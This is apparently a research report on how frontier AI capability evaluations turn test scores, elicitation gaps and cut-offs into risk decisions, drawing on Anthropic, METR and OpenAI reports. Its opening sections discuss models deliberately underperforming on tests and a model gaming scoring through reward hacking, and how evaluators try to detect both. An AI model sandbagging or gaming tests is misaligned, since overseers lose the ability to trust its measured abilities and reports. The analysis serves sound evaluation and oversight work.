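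It is hardest to show that a model is not underperforming deliberately. In 2024, Goemans and colleagues thought that the models of the time were very unlikely to be capable of this. They recommended training the model on successful examples, which should make it harder to hide an ability, though they admitted that this could fail. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) describes how METR had AI systems review GPT-5's written reasoning, which helped it conclude that strategic underperformance was unlikely. METR also obtained OpenAI's answers to a checklist of ways in which the results could mislead. In separate experiments, METR found that models which needed written reasoning to use a hidden clue almost always revealed that they were using it. This is reassuring about complicated deception, but less so about a model that could fail a task on purpose without needing to reason in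 writing.

### Scores that are too high

A test can also overstate a model's ability if the model games it. The same review of GPT-5's reasoning found many cases of reward hacking. A partly AI-generated news article by Smith reports that GPT-5.4's time horizon on METR's tasks was about 5.7 hours when METR counted such attempts as failures, and that its higher score depended on gaming the test. The lower figure is more useful for judging a threshold about reliable research work. If the threshold is about hacking, evaluators should look at how the model cheated, since tampering with the scoring software may take some of the skill they are worried about.

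Leaked answers also make old public tests harder to trust. Gringras and Salahshoor cite an earlier audit of 255 studies, which found that researchers had exposed about 4.7 million benchmark items to ChatGPT models within a year. Exposure doesn't prove that a model learned the answers.

If a model has memorised the answers to a share c of the tasks and solves the others at a rate p, its score is

c + (1 − c) × p.

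If a model has memorised a fifth of the answers, a score of 60% implies a success rate of only 50% on unfamiliar tasks. The evaluator should make this correction before adding the elicitation gap. If better elicitation would multiply the odds of success by 1.8, the corrected 50% becomes 64%, while the uncorrected 60% would become 73%. The two errors nearly cancel in this example, since 64% is close to the original score of 60%. A developer can't assume that they will cancel on other tests, because memorised answers inflate scores mostly on old public tests, while a tight token budget lowers them mostly on long tasks.

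### What would settle the question

Evaluators could find out fairly cheaply how much limited computing time lowers scores. They would report scores at several budgets, raising the budget until scores level off or it exceeds what the relevant attackers could afford. At AISI's average of $10 a run, 100 hacking tasks with five attempts each would cost about $5,000. Much longer tasks would cost far more, because AISI expects week-long work to need billions of tokens. AISI is trying to forecast results at high budgets from cheaper runs, but nobody yet knows how well that works.

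To measure gains from methods discovered after a model is first tested, developers would have to keep old models available, store a set of unpublished tasks, and retest each model after six and twelve months with the best methods then known. They should also publish retests that found no gains. Prizes for outside teams would help, since $7,500 was enough to attract agents that beat one of the organisers' own. At least some of those teams would need permission to train the model further, under tight security, because otherwise the data would leave out what someone who stole the weights could do.

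None of these retests would reliably expose a model that underperforms on purpose. To estimate how often evaluators would miss one, a developer could train a model to conceal a harmless skill, then ask a separate team to find the skill without telling them what it is. If the team missed it in four of 20 trials, 20% would be a reasonable starting value for u. A model that learned to conceal a skill without anyone training it to might be harder to catch.

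## Where the danger threshold lies on the test's scale

An evaluator who knew exactly what a model could score with perfect elicitation would still have to decide which score is dangerous. Capability thresholds rarely specify a score. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 uses two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches CB-1 if it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon, and CB-2 if it could functionally replace the rare experts needed to develop a new one. Anthropic judged, with some uncertainty, that Mythos 5.1 had reached CB-1 but not CB-2.

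In the 20-of-50 example, the evaluator assumed a cut-off of 60%, with a standard deviation of 10 points. To justify a number like that, someone has to connect the test score to what the model can do in the real world, and then connect that ability to the threshold's wording.

### Two links between a percentage and a phrase

A test score may not reflect real ability because the test's tasks only approximate real work. *What Did We Actually Measure?* (Batalis, 2026) gives the example of a model that can spot errors added to published laboratory protocols. That isn't direct evidence that the model can help a user find out why an experiment failed, since the cause may be a contaminated sample or poor technique, which the protocol's text wouldn't show.

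The same link can also weaken over time. Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *The Benchmark Ceiling*, write a test score as

score = true quality + systematic bias + noise / B.

B is the test's validity, which depends on how well its tasks separate the strongest models. Tasks do that best when they are about as hard as those models can manage, so B falls as the models start to solve nearly everything. If B halves, 5 points of noise become 10. The bias, which can come from leaked answers, does not depend on B. A cut-off that was right for last year's models may therefore correspond to a different real ability in this year's.

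People can agree on how much a model helps novices and still disagree about whether it crosses the danger threshold. Suppose novices complete a dangerous procedure 10% of the time without AI. A model that scores 20% on a biology test doesn't help them, but each further percentage point on the test raises their success rate by half a percentage point. The cut-off score then depends on what "meaningful help" means. The last column shows what happens if the evaluator has also overestimated how much help a higher score implies, and each further point raises novices' success rate by only a quarter of a point.

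| Meaning of "meaningful help" | Cut-off at half a point per test point | Cut-off at a quarter of a point |
|---|---|---|
| Success doubles to 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Success triples to 30% | 60% | 100% |
| Success quadruples to 40% | 80% | no score is high enough |

The model that solved 20 of 50 tasks had an estimated score of 50.4% after the evaluator allowed for better elicitation, with a standard deviation of 10.5 percentage points. The probability that it crosses the danger threshold is about 84% if the cut-off is 40%, 18% if it is 60% and 0.2% if it is 80%. Two evaluators who agree on every measurement could therefore reach opposite decisions if they interpret one adjective in the threshold's description differently and so choose different cut-offs.

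### Comparing the model with experts

The simplest way to place a cut-off is to give people the same test and use their score. If a threshold concerns replacing experts, the cut-off is the experts' score.

*Evaluating Claude’s bioinformatics research capabilities with BioMysteryBench* (2026) describes a biology test that Anthropic built in April 2026 and that compares AI models with human experts. The test has 99 questions that specialists wrote from real, messy datasets, according to tokenfeed's *claude now matches human experts at bioinformatics per anthropic*. One task is to work out which organ a set of genetic data came from. Panels of experts also tried the questions. Pulse 2.0's *Anthropic Releases BioMysteryBench To Evaluate AI Capabilities In Bioinformatics Research* reports that Claude Sonnet 4.6 and stronger models reliably solved most of the questions that people could solve,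 and that Claude Mythos Preview solved 30% of those that no panel could.

Mythos Preview passes a cut-off set at the experts' level, but this does not show that it could replace a bioinformatician. The questions the panels failed are a selected group, and the panels probably failed some of them by bad luck. If five experts each had an independent 20% chance of solving a question, all five would fail about a third of the time. The experts' true ability on these questions is therefore somewhat above zero. The test also leaves out a large part of the job, since a specialist had already found the dataset and thought of a question worth asking.

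Human scores are even less useful for thresholds defined by how much better novices do with the model's help, because a model can know far more than an expert and still be unable to teach a beginner to use a pipette.

### Trials with and without the model

A controlled trial measures that help directly, so it largely avoids the first link. Researchers randomly assign people to work with or without the model and compare how many succeed.

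The best biological example is the 153-person laboratory trial in which models from mid-2025 had no significant effect. It suggests that the dangerous score is above those models' scores on written tests. It can't show how far above, because that would require testing a model that did help.

The trial may not even establish the lower limit very firmly. Suppose there were about 76 people in each group and 10% of those without AI succeeded. The success rate with AI would have to reach about 27% for the trial to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If AI doubled the success rate to 20%, which many people would call a "meaningful" increase, the trial would miss the difference more than half the time.

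Trials are also slow. By the time researchers have recruited participants, run the experiment and published the results, developers have usually released better models.

### Asking experts

Developers often ask experts to estimate how much a model helps, rather than running a trial that compares work done with and without it. For Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic had teams use the model on research scenarios, and graders scored their reports. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the results. In a scenario about bacteriophages, which are viruses that infect bacteria, 13 of 16 participants said they couldn't have finished the task in 16 hours without the model. The graders estimated that reproducing the submissions without it would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 days for Claude Opus 5.5.

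Taken literally, 15 eight-hour days compressed into 16 hours is a speed-up of more than seven times. But the 15 days is a guess about work nobody did, and the participants were guessing too. The graders also never gave a report more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility. A model that saves weeks of work on a plan that probably won't succeed might be close to replacing rare experts if the threshold is about labour, but a long way off if it is about judgment. Anthropic decided the model had not reached CB-2. Mowshowitz agrees but asks how high the numbers would have to be to change that decision. This is the right question, because the cut-off can rise with the scores if nobody sets it beforehand.

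Evaluators also have to rely on judgment when tests can't measure the limit of a model's ability. METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks in June and couldn't establish an upper limit on the model's ability. It still judged the model likely unable to fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks, partly because it had seen the model misread subtle instructions and choose poor measures of success. In November, METR (2026) was uncertain about Mythos 5.2 but thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI research. These conclusions are sensible, but they don't include a score at which METR would change its mind. Asking a developer's own staff has further problems. For example, METR (2026) found that a staff survey at Anthropic provided little evidence about risk, partly because of its small sample and its framing.

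### Working back from known systems

If evaluators know what some models can do in the real world, they can use those models' test scores to estimate where the danger threshold lies on the test. For example, OpenAI recently rated GPT-5.6 Sol below its Critical threshold for cybersecurity and Astra above it. In Irregular's tests of attacks on real software and hardware, GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded in 34 of 226 (15%) and Astra in 86 of 226 (38%). If both ratings are right, the threshold on Irregular's test is between 15% and 38%.

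If the threshold is equally likely to be anywhere in that range, a new model that scored 30% would have about a 65% probability of having crossed it, before allowing for error in the scores. Each further model that OpenAI rated with confidence would narrow the range.

Unlike the others, this method mostly cancels out the elicitation gap if evaluators elicit every model's abilities about equally well. A test that understates every model's abilities then understates the cut-off by the same amount.

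It also has the drawback that someone must first build a model above the threshold and recognise it as such. OpenAI could find out what Astra could do by letting it attack software in isolation, but nobody should calibrate a biological threshold by waiting to see which model helps someone start an epidemic. The range also depends on the ratings being accurate. If Sol had already crossed the threshold without OpenAI noticing, the true cut-off would be below 15%.

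### CoBench and the 85%

Anthropic's CoBench, which appears in the company's August 2026 *Risk Report*, is one of the few tests with a published number for a "replace our researchers" threshold. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* explains that CoBench uses problems that came up inside Anthropic and have since been solved. The model has to diagnose the root cause of each problem, and its score is the share it gets right, excluding tasks that Mythos Preview does reliably.

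Anthropic thinks a model that scored 85% could fully substitute for its research staff. Mythos Preview scored 54.8% and Mythos 5 scored 50.3%. The best score, 62.8%, came from Model 2, which SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) describes as more capable than Mythos 5.

A human baseline would help to assess the 85% cut-off. The staff as a whole presumably solved close to 100% of the problems, since the set excludes any that nobody solved. But one researcher with an afternoon and the same files might diagnose only 60%. Model 2 would then already match a typical researcher at this task, while still falling short of the whole staff. The right comparison depends on the threshold, and Anthropic claims that current models can't replace its *entire* set of research scientists and engineers, which suggests a cut-off above 85%.

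The danger threshold could also be lower. A company can run thousands of copies of a model day and night, so the copies might replace the staff even if each one misses problems that a good researcher would catch.

Neither argument addresses the larger problem that diagnosis is only part of research. Researchers also have to choose the problem and decide which results matter, and METR found Mythos 5 lacking in both skills. A model could therefore score 95% on CoBench and still spend a month on the wrong experiment.

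The filter also makes the number harder to interpret. Suppose it removed half of the original problems, and Model 2 could solve all the removed problems. The model's score on the full set would be 81%, and the 85% cut-off would become about 93%. If Anthropic later filtered the set again using a stronger model, every score would fall, and it would need a new cut-off.

To see how much the choice matters, suppose CoBench has 100 unrelated tasks. Suppose also that the elicitation gap follows the wider distribution suggested earlier for unfamiliar tests, in which better elicitation adds 0.51 to a model's log-odds on average, with a standard deviation of 0.8.

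| Cut-off | Increase in Model 2's odds needed to reach it | Crossing probability, sampling error only | Crossing probability with elicitation gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 1.4 times | about 6% | 59% |
| 85% | 3.4 times | negligible | 20% |
| 90% | 5.3 times | negligible | 8% |

Lowering the cut-off from 90% to 70% multiplies the probability of crossing it by about seven. Someone who thought the cut-off had a one-half chance of being 85%, and a one-quarter chance each of being 70% or 90%, would put the probability at about 27%. That is higher than the 20% for a cut-off certain to be 85%, because the chance that the cut-off is 70% raises the estimate more than the chance that it is 90% lowers it.

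These figures shouldn't be read as the probability that Model 2 can replace Anthropic's researchers. The elicitation gap comes from other tests, and Anthropic has a strong incentive to get the most out of a model it built for its own use. The company has also watched its staff work with the model, which provides evidence about the cut-off. If that experience firmly showed that Model 2 can't replace them, the probability that the cut-off is as low as 70% would fall from 25% to 14%. More such experience with stronger models would be the most natural way to test the 85% figure.

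### Limits based on pretraining loss

In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (November 2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, argues that developers should replace the test with a model's ability to predict text, using it as a shared measure of progress to inform common safety standards.

During pretraining, the first and usually largest stage of training, a model learns to predict the next token in a huge body of text. Its loss is

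−(average of ln q),

where q is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. Lower is better. A loss of 0.99 corresponds to a typical q of about 37%, and a loss of 0.76 to about 47%. (Perplexity is the same measure on a different scale.)

*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) says that OpenAI published the loss of 13 models on a fixed set of data from its own codebase, which it had held out of training. *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (overfeed.news, 2026) lists some of these losses, including about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and about 0.91 for GPT-4. A model at about 0.76 started producing groundbreaking mathematics, and OpenAI expects further transformative abilities between 0.68 and 0.70.

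Loss is an attractive measure because it moves smoothly, doesn't saturate the way a set of puzzles does, and can be measured before a model has learned to act as an agent. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) describes a limit under which each developer would promise not to go past a given level, defined by loss and other measurements, until its ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a particular milestone.

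OpenAI chose a threshold of 0.68 to 0.70 by extrapolating from what earlier models could do at higher losses. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky's objection that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which loss. Developers also have little time to find out, because Cotra, Denain and Cunningham estimate that loss has recently fallen by about 0.156 a year, seven times the earlier rate. At that pace, developers would get from 0.76 to 0.70 in under five months, compared with almost three years at the earlier rate.

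Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on December 4 with Anthropic's own loss curve and three objections. The most basic objection is that loss does not account for reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which a model practises tasks such as coding and is rewarded for good results. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) gives the figures from Kaplan's article, with capability measured on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index.

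| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o3 are almost identical in loss but 22 points apart in capability. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of that gain to reinforcement learning. If Anthropic's index has the same scale as Epoch AI's, a model at 127 should score about 19% on the benchmark WeirdML, and a model 22 points higher, at 149, about 57%. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet also had nearly equal losses but differed less in capability, with index values of 130, 133 and 140.

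A limit at a loss of 0.90 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, though o3 was 12 points more capable. A limit on loss in effect tests a model before most of its elicitation. A safe margin would have to cover everything that later training could add, which was at least 22 points for GPT-4o.

Kaplan also objects that developers could change the measured loss by adjusting how they train the model or format the evaluation, and that a cap would push them towards more reinforcement learning, which could be the more dangerous route. Each company measures loss on its own code, so outsiders can compare how fast the curves fall but not the values themselves. A limit of 0.70 would therefore mean different things at OpenAI and Anthropic.

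Pachocki and Kaplan disagree less than it may appear, since Pachocki's limits would include other measurements and Kaplan agrees that loss is an excellent research tool. Loss is a reasonable early warning that a company's next models may be much stronger, but it is a poor cut-off for any particular danger because models with the same loss can have very different abilities. Kaplan would combine several measures, including overall capability, the ability to evade monitoring and how much AI is speeding up AI research, and each measure would need its own cut-off.

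### Pinning down the cut-off

For thresholds about novices, the most useful experiment would be a trial of several models with different test scores. It would show how quickly real success rises with the score, not just whether one model helped. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in success from 10% to 20%, researchers would need about 200 people in each group. Testing three models and a group without AI would take about 800 people, five times as many as the earlier trial. The trial could include older models, which are as useful as new ones for mapping the scale.

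Before the trial starts, a regulator or an independent panel should define "meaningful help", for example as doubling novices' success, because no experiment can determine what the phrase should mean.

For CoBench, Anthropic could ask researchers from other teams to diagnose problems they haven't seen, with the same files the model gets and a fixed amount of time. That would at least show whether 85% is above or below what its own staff can do. Anthropic could test the cut-off more directly by giving a model one small team's work for a month, under close monitoring, and having people who don't know which team used the model judge the results. The 85% cut-off is too high if models that score 70% do as well as the human team. If models that score 90% still choose the wrong experiments, CoBench is measuring the wrong skill.

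## Where published reports treat a score as a probability

To check a developer's decision, an outsider needs the score, an estimate of the elicitation gap, the cut-off and the uncertainty in all three. Published reports often base a verdict on a score but leave out at least one of these. The verdict may still be right. In the clearest case, Anthropic used a staff survey to support its claim that one risk was "very low", and the claim was probably correct.

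### Sixteen staff and a "very low" risk

In February 2026, Anthropic published its first risk report under its revised policy, rating four dangers. One was automated research, where AI does most of the work of advancing a field such as robotics, weapons or AI itself. Progress could then become fast enough to upset the balance of power between countries, or people could lose control of the systems doing the work. Anthropic gave the risk of such a catastrophe its lowest rating of the four, "very low", although it thought the damage could be a multiple of what the other three might cause.

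Most of the relevant tests had become too easy for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's strongest model at the time. On one internal set of research tasks, the model scored 0.613. The designer of those tasks had used judgment to set a threshold of 0.6, below which Anthropic could rule out that a model matched an entry-level researcher. Since the test could no longer rule this out, Anthropic relied mainly on a survey.

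Anthropic asked 16 of its technical staff whether better scaffolding and tools could turn Opus 4.6 into a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months. It reported that none of them thought the model had reached this level. Staff thought the model couldn't manage a vague, week-long task by itself and had too little information about the company to set priorities.

METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) points out that the lowest answer available was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". Someone who thought the chance was 1% and someone who thought it was 45% had to choose the same answer. If all 16 respondents chose it, their average estimate could be anything from zero to almost 50%.

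Five of them gave a higher answer at first, and Anthropic then contacted them. It reported that they had been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. One of the five never directly answered the question, though Anthropic told METR that this person "was clearly answering something different". In its original review, METR objected that Anthropic had counted a missing response as a negative one. An accurate summary would have been that 15 people put the chance below 50% after the follow-ups and one didn't answer. METR expected Anthropic to correct this and dropped the objection from an updated review.

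If each of the five meant at least 50% by their first answer, the average across all 16 was at least about 16%, even if the other 11 thought the chance was zero.

METR saw no sign that Anthropic had put strong pressure on the five, but it had only summaries of the follow-up conversations. It worried that people may feel more pressure to give a reassuring answer in a conversation than in a survey. As far as METR's account shows, nobody asked the other 11 whether they had been thinking of a harder threshold, so the corrections could only make the model look less capable.

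The survey's wording may also have encouraged low answers. Its title named the safety level at stake, and the key question appeared under a heading about capabilities "that we don't expect to see in the next 3 months".

Finally, METR questioned whether staff can judge such things at all. In its 2025 trial, experienced programmers believed that AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them 19% slower. People who use a tool every day can therefore be wrong even about the direction of its effect. This error would lead staff to overrate a model, so it isn't evidence that Anthropic's survey understated the risk.

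### What would have justified the rating

Anthropic's best defence is that the survey asked about a much lower level of capability than the dangerous one. A model that can replace one junior researcher is still far from automating the work of the whole staff. Suppose there was a 40% chance that Opus 4.6 could replace a junior researcher, a 5% chance that a model able to do that could also automate the whole staff's work, and a 10% chance that a model able to do both would cause a catastrophe. The overall risk of catastrophe would then be 0.2%.

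But that argument depends on the 5% and the 10%, and Anthropic published neither figure. It wrote that the probabilities were hard to assess and that it had no consensus on a specific likelihood. METR also disputes that full automation is the only route to the danger. If AI did all the engineering, ran the experiments and analysed the results, progress could speed up enormously even if people still chose the research direction.

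METR nevertheless agreed that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low. It relied on its own tests and on months of public use without any credible report of the model automating a dangerous field. The lack of reports is decent evidence. If such an ability had only a 10% chance of going unreported, someone who initially thought there was a 20% chance that the model had it should lower that estimate to about 2%.

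However, the months of public use came after the release, so they couldn't have justified it. METR wrote that it would likely have disagreed with Anthropic's conclusion if it had had only the evidence in the original report.

It suggests offering "Very unlikely within 3 mo (<1% chance)" as an answer or letting people write any percentage, surveying more staff, using neutral wording, and reporting how much each person had used the model. These changes would take little effort, but surveying more staff would help less than it seems to, because colleagues who use the same model for similar work probably share the same blind spots.

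Anthropic had received a similar complaint in November 2025, when Hjalmar Wijk criticized a system card in which heavy users reported a median doubling of their productivity. Wijk, quoted by wunan on the forum LessWrong, suspected that these reports were inflated but saw "very little evidence ruling out imminent dramatic AI R&D acceleration". Anthropic's February survey also found a median doubling, with answers ranging from 30% to 700%.

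### A doubling in the pace of progress

By August 2026, Anthropic had a new threshold for automated AI research. Mowshowitz quotes it as "a doubling of the pace of progress beyond pre-AI-acceleration rates", and the doubling has to come from AI's contribution to the research. Anthropic regards such a doubling as a potential early warning. It most fears self-reinforcing AI research with an effect equal to at least a thousandfold scale-up within a year.

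Anthropic judged in August that it had not met the threshold, but it was less confident than in earlier reports. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) quotes the company's explanation that its most concrete tests "no longer capture increases in models' capabilities".

The public version of the August report said AI was speeding up Anthropic's research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR also read a private version. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's central estimate in that version was just below 2, and that the company thought this more likely to be too high than too low. The company then added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated that one leading indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative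 than "less than two".

This is a real example of an estimate below the cut-off being presented as if the threshold were clearly unmet. If an estimate of 1.97 is as likely to be too low as too high, the probability that the true value is at least 2 is just under half. Anthropic believed its estimate was probably too high, which would reduce that probability, perhaps to a third, but few people who read "not yet" would guess it was that high.

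In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 5, 2026), METR accepted that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on July 15 was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the early-warning threshold.

On the same day, METR published its own estimate of the speed-up, after 11 weeks with Anthropic's internal data. AP (2026) reported that Anthropic was developing its systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier. METR's finding covered only well-specified tasks and was far less certain. The figures below come from Brinsa and from Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026).

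| Basis for the estimate | Speed-up compared with March 2024 to October 2025 |
|---|---|
| Main analysis of Anthropic's capability index | 1.9 times (interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other assumptions about the difficulty of tasks | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from other companies included | 1.4 times |
| Overall judgment of most of METR's team | about 2 times; 1.3 or 3 would not surprise them |

The interval in the first row covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. METR's team considered a speed-up of 1.3 unsurprising, but a reader who mistook this interval for the total uncertainty would conclude that such a speed-up was nearly impossible.

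If we treat 1.3 to 3 as a 90% range for the speed-up on a logarithmic scale, the probability of crossing the threshold is roughly 30%. The probability that the pace of progress has at least doubled is higher, about 48%, but the threshold counts only the part of the acceleration that AI caused, which METR tentatively put at 80%. The total speed-up therefore has to reach 2.25 for AI's share alone to double the old pace.

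*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a firmer conclusion from METR's Ajeya Cotra, who thought from reading METR's assessment and Anthropic's policy that the company appeared to have already crossed the threshold. The 30% could be too low, because the 80% is a subjective estimate and METR had seen evidence that the public hasn't.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it did this to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Its co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other labs how to speed up. METR complained that readers had to rely on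 its judgment "much more than would be ideal".

### From "not met" to "met"

Anthropic changed its position within days. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) traces the wording through the company's filings for its planned share sale. In an earlier filing, Anthropic warned that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On November 9, it said in its system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 that this model had not met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". On November 10, it announced in a new filing that it had met the threshold, basing this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, "rather than on what we have observed from current models".

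Zinner points out that both November statements can be true, since the first is about one model and the second is about where the company expects its research to go. The table lists the evidence separately from the decisions.

| | August 2026 | November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Measured | One indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97 | Capability index rose 1.9 times as fast as before |
| Estimated | AI's effect probably below 2, plausibly above (Anthropic) | About 2 in total, with 80% of the acceleration due to AI (METR) |
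| Forecast | None behind the published decision | Future models will bring the speed-up to the threshold (Anthropic) |
| Decided | Threshold not met | Threshold met |

The main change between August and November was that Anthropic based its decision on a forecast. The two measured figures are for different quantities, but neither gives much sign of a jump in progress, which someone might infer from the decisions alone.

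Acting on a forecast is sensible if precautions take months to prepare, and the policy counts expected as well as observed acceleration. But the announcement contained no probability and no date by which Anthropic expected to observe the doubling, so nobody can score the forecast later.

### Large multipliers that measure something else

Staff at Anthropic often report speed-ups far greater than a factor of 2. Brinsa describes informal polls in October in which staff estimated, on average, that the company's best internal model made them 12 times faster at their own work. Several steps separate faster individual work from faster model improvement, and the speed-up tends to shrink at each step.

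METR (2026) worked through one of these steps in July, starting from an eightfold increase in the amount of code Anthropic's contributors produce. When AI makes coding cheaper, researchers do more of it, so the amount of code rises faster than their overall productivity. In the simplest version of METR's model, if coding made up a share β of researchers' work before AI, then

overall productivity gain = 8^β.

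If coding was a quarter of the work, researchers became 1.7 times as productive. If it was a third, they became 2 times as productive, and if it was half, 2.8 times. The full model also includes how easily coding can substitute for other work, but by a mathematical coincidence this makes little difference when the increase in code is close to eightfold.

A twofold productivity gain still doesn't double the pace of progress, because researchers have to wait for training runs and many of their extra experiments lead nowhere. People's estimates also depend on the question. In a survey by METR (2026), participants' median estimate was that AI had tripled their speed, but their median estimates for the value of their work were that AI had multiplied it by between 1.4 and 2. METR had tentative reasons to think even those estimates were too high.

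### Error bars near a cut-off

Anthropic's February report also describes a trial in which people had two days to plan how to acquire a biological weapon. Those with only the internet scored 25% on average, while those who also had Claude Opus 4, with its safeguards removed, scored 63% ± 13%, or 2.53 times as much. This was below the cut-off for stronger protections, which was 2.8 times.

How far below depends on the meaning of "± 13%", which the table of results does not define. It could be one standard error or a 95% interval. The control group's 25% must also have some error, assumed here to be 5 points. The next table shows the probability that the true ratio was at least 2.8, and adds Claude Sonnet 4, a smaller model.

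| | Claude Opus 4 | Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Score | 63% ± 13% | 42% ± 11% |
| Ratio to the control group | 2.53 | 1.70 |
| Probability of 2.8 or more, if ± is a 95% interval | 15% | negligible |
| If ± is one standard error | 30% | 0.5% |
| If the control score also has a standard error of 5 points | 36% | 6% |

Anthropic didn't treat Opus 4's score of 2.53 as proof that the model was safe, and gave it the stronger protections. Leaving Sonnet 4 under the baseline protections is harder to justify once the error in the control score is included. There could then be a 6% chance that the model had reached the cut-off, even though the cut-off is more than two standard errors above its score. Anthropic had other evidence about both models, including that every participant in the Opus 4 trial made critical mistakes.

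A score of zero also has to be converted into a probability. Google DeepMind concluded that Gemini 3 Pro was below its critical level for cyberattacks after the model solved none of 13 multi-stage challenges. That conclusion is missing an estimate of how many of those challenges a model at the critical level would solve. If the probability of a crossing was 30% before the test, and a model at that level would solve 20% of such challenges, a score of zero reduces the probability to about 2%. If it would solve only 10%, the probability is still about 10%.

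Google DeepMind did allow many attempts at each challenge and kept its precautions in place. But without an estimate of how a dangerous model would have done, readers can't tell whether the 13 failures make it very unlikely that the model is dangerous or leave a one-in-ten chance that it is.

### Trials that find no significant effect

OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (January 2024) reports a trial in which 50 biology experts and 50 students did research tasks with or without GPT-4. On a 10-point scale for accuracy, experts with GPT-4 scored an average of 0.88 points higher than those without it, and students scored 0.25 points higher. Neither difference was statistically significant, and OpenAI concluded that GPT-4 gave "at most a mild uplift".

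A non-significant result doesn't establish the upper limit that "at most" implies. With about 25 experts in each group, and if individual scores had a standard deviation of 2 points, the 95% interval around 0.88 would run from about −0.2 to 2.0. The trial would be compatible with both no effect and an increase of 2 points out of 10. To justify "at most mild", OpenAI had to decide beforehand how large an increase would be worrying and show that the interval excluded it.

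OpenAI gave a fair answer to part of this criticism by calling the result inconclusive and discussing why statistical significance is a poor way to judge a model's risk. Other people can easily leave out those cautions when they repeat the headline.

METR was more careful with its own trial of whether AI tools speed up software developers. In February, METR (2026) warned that its new data gave "an unreliable signal". More developers were refusing to take part because they didn't want to work without AI, which probably removed the people who benefited most. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, and it couldn't reliably time developers who ran several AI agents at once. It therefore didn't treat the result as evidence that AI had little effect, and thought the tools were likely helping developers more than they had a year earlier.

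### What does "low" mean?

In February, Anthropic rated two of the four dangers it assessed "very low but not negligible", one "very low" and one "low risk, but with substantial uncertainty". Mowshowitz complains that nothing strictly defines the difference between "very low", "low" and "medium", so the final rating is a matter of feel. One reader could take "very low" to mean less than 1% a year and another less than one in a million.

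The labels also don't show how far an estimate has moved. In August, Anthropic raised its rating of the risk of high-stakes harm from misaligned models from "very low" to "low" because of recent cybersecurity incidents. Mowshowitz noticed that it had also retroactively changed one of its February ratings in the same way. Either change could mean that the estimated probability had doubled or risen a hundredfold.

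The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes another disclosure in the August report. From May 2025 to April 2026, the classifiers meant to block help with biological weapons did not run on the platforms where contractors give feedback on Anthropic's models. About 50,000 people had access and generated around 133 million exchanges. Anthropic's February rating for known chemical and biological weapons, "very low but not negligible", came near the end of that period. If the rating had been a number built from stated assumptions, an outsider could change the one about the classifiers and see how much the result changed.

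Developers may not know these probabilities well enough to publish precise figures, but they could define each label as a range. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change does this in its reports, where "very unlikely" means a probability of at most 10% and "exceptionally unlikely" means at most 1%. The ranges for catastrophes would have to extend much lower, but even a range spanning a factor of ten would be more informative than the word "low".

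### Reports that do better

METR's November assessment is a good example to follow, despite its redactions. METR gives its main estimate, states what the interval leaves out, shows how other assumptions change the result, and labels the 80% as subjective. It also published a table of the important evidence that it could and couldn't discuss. METR did not give a probability that Anthropic had crossed the threshold, but it published enough to calculate the rough 30% above.

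METR's *Progress Report* (2025) describes the checklist that OpenAI answered about GPT-5. It also describes an attempt to judge whether near-future models would be dangerous, which a score alone can't show.

OpenAI reported two versions of Astra's biology score, one counting refusals as failures and the other as correct, so readers could likewise see how much the answer depended on that choice.

### What the STREAM standard asks for

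STREAM (*A Standard for Transparently Reporting Evaluations in AI Model Reports*) is a 2025 proposal to make such reporting routine. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues developed it with advice from 23 experts in government, universities, civil society and AI companies. It applies first to benchmarks for chemical and biological risks, and comes with a three-page template for developers.

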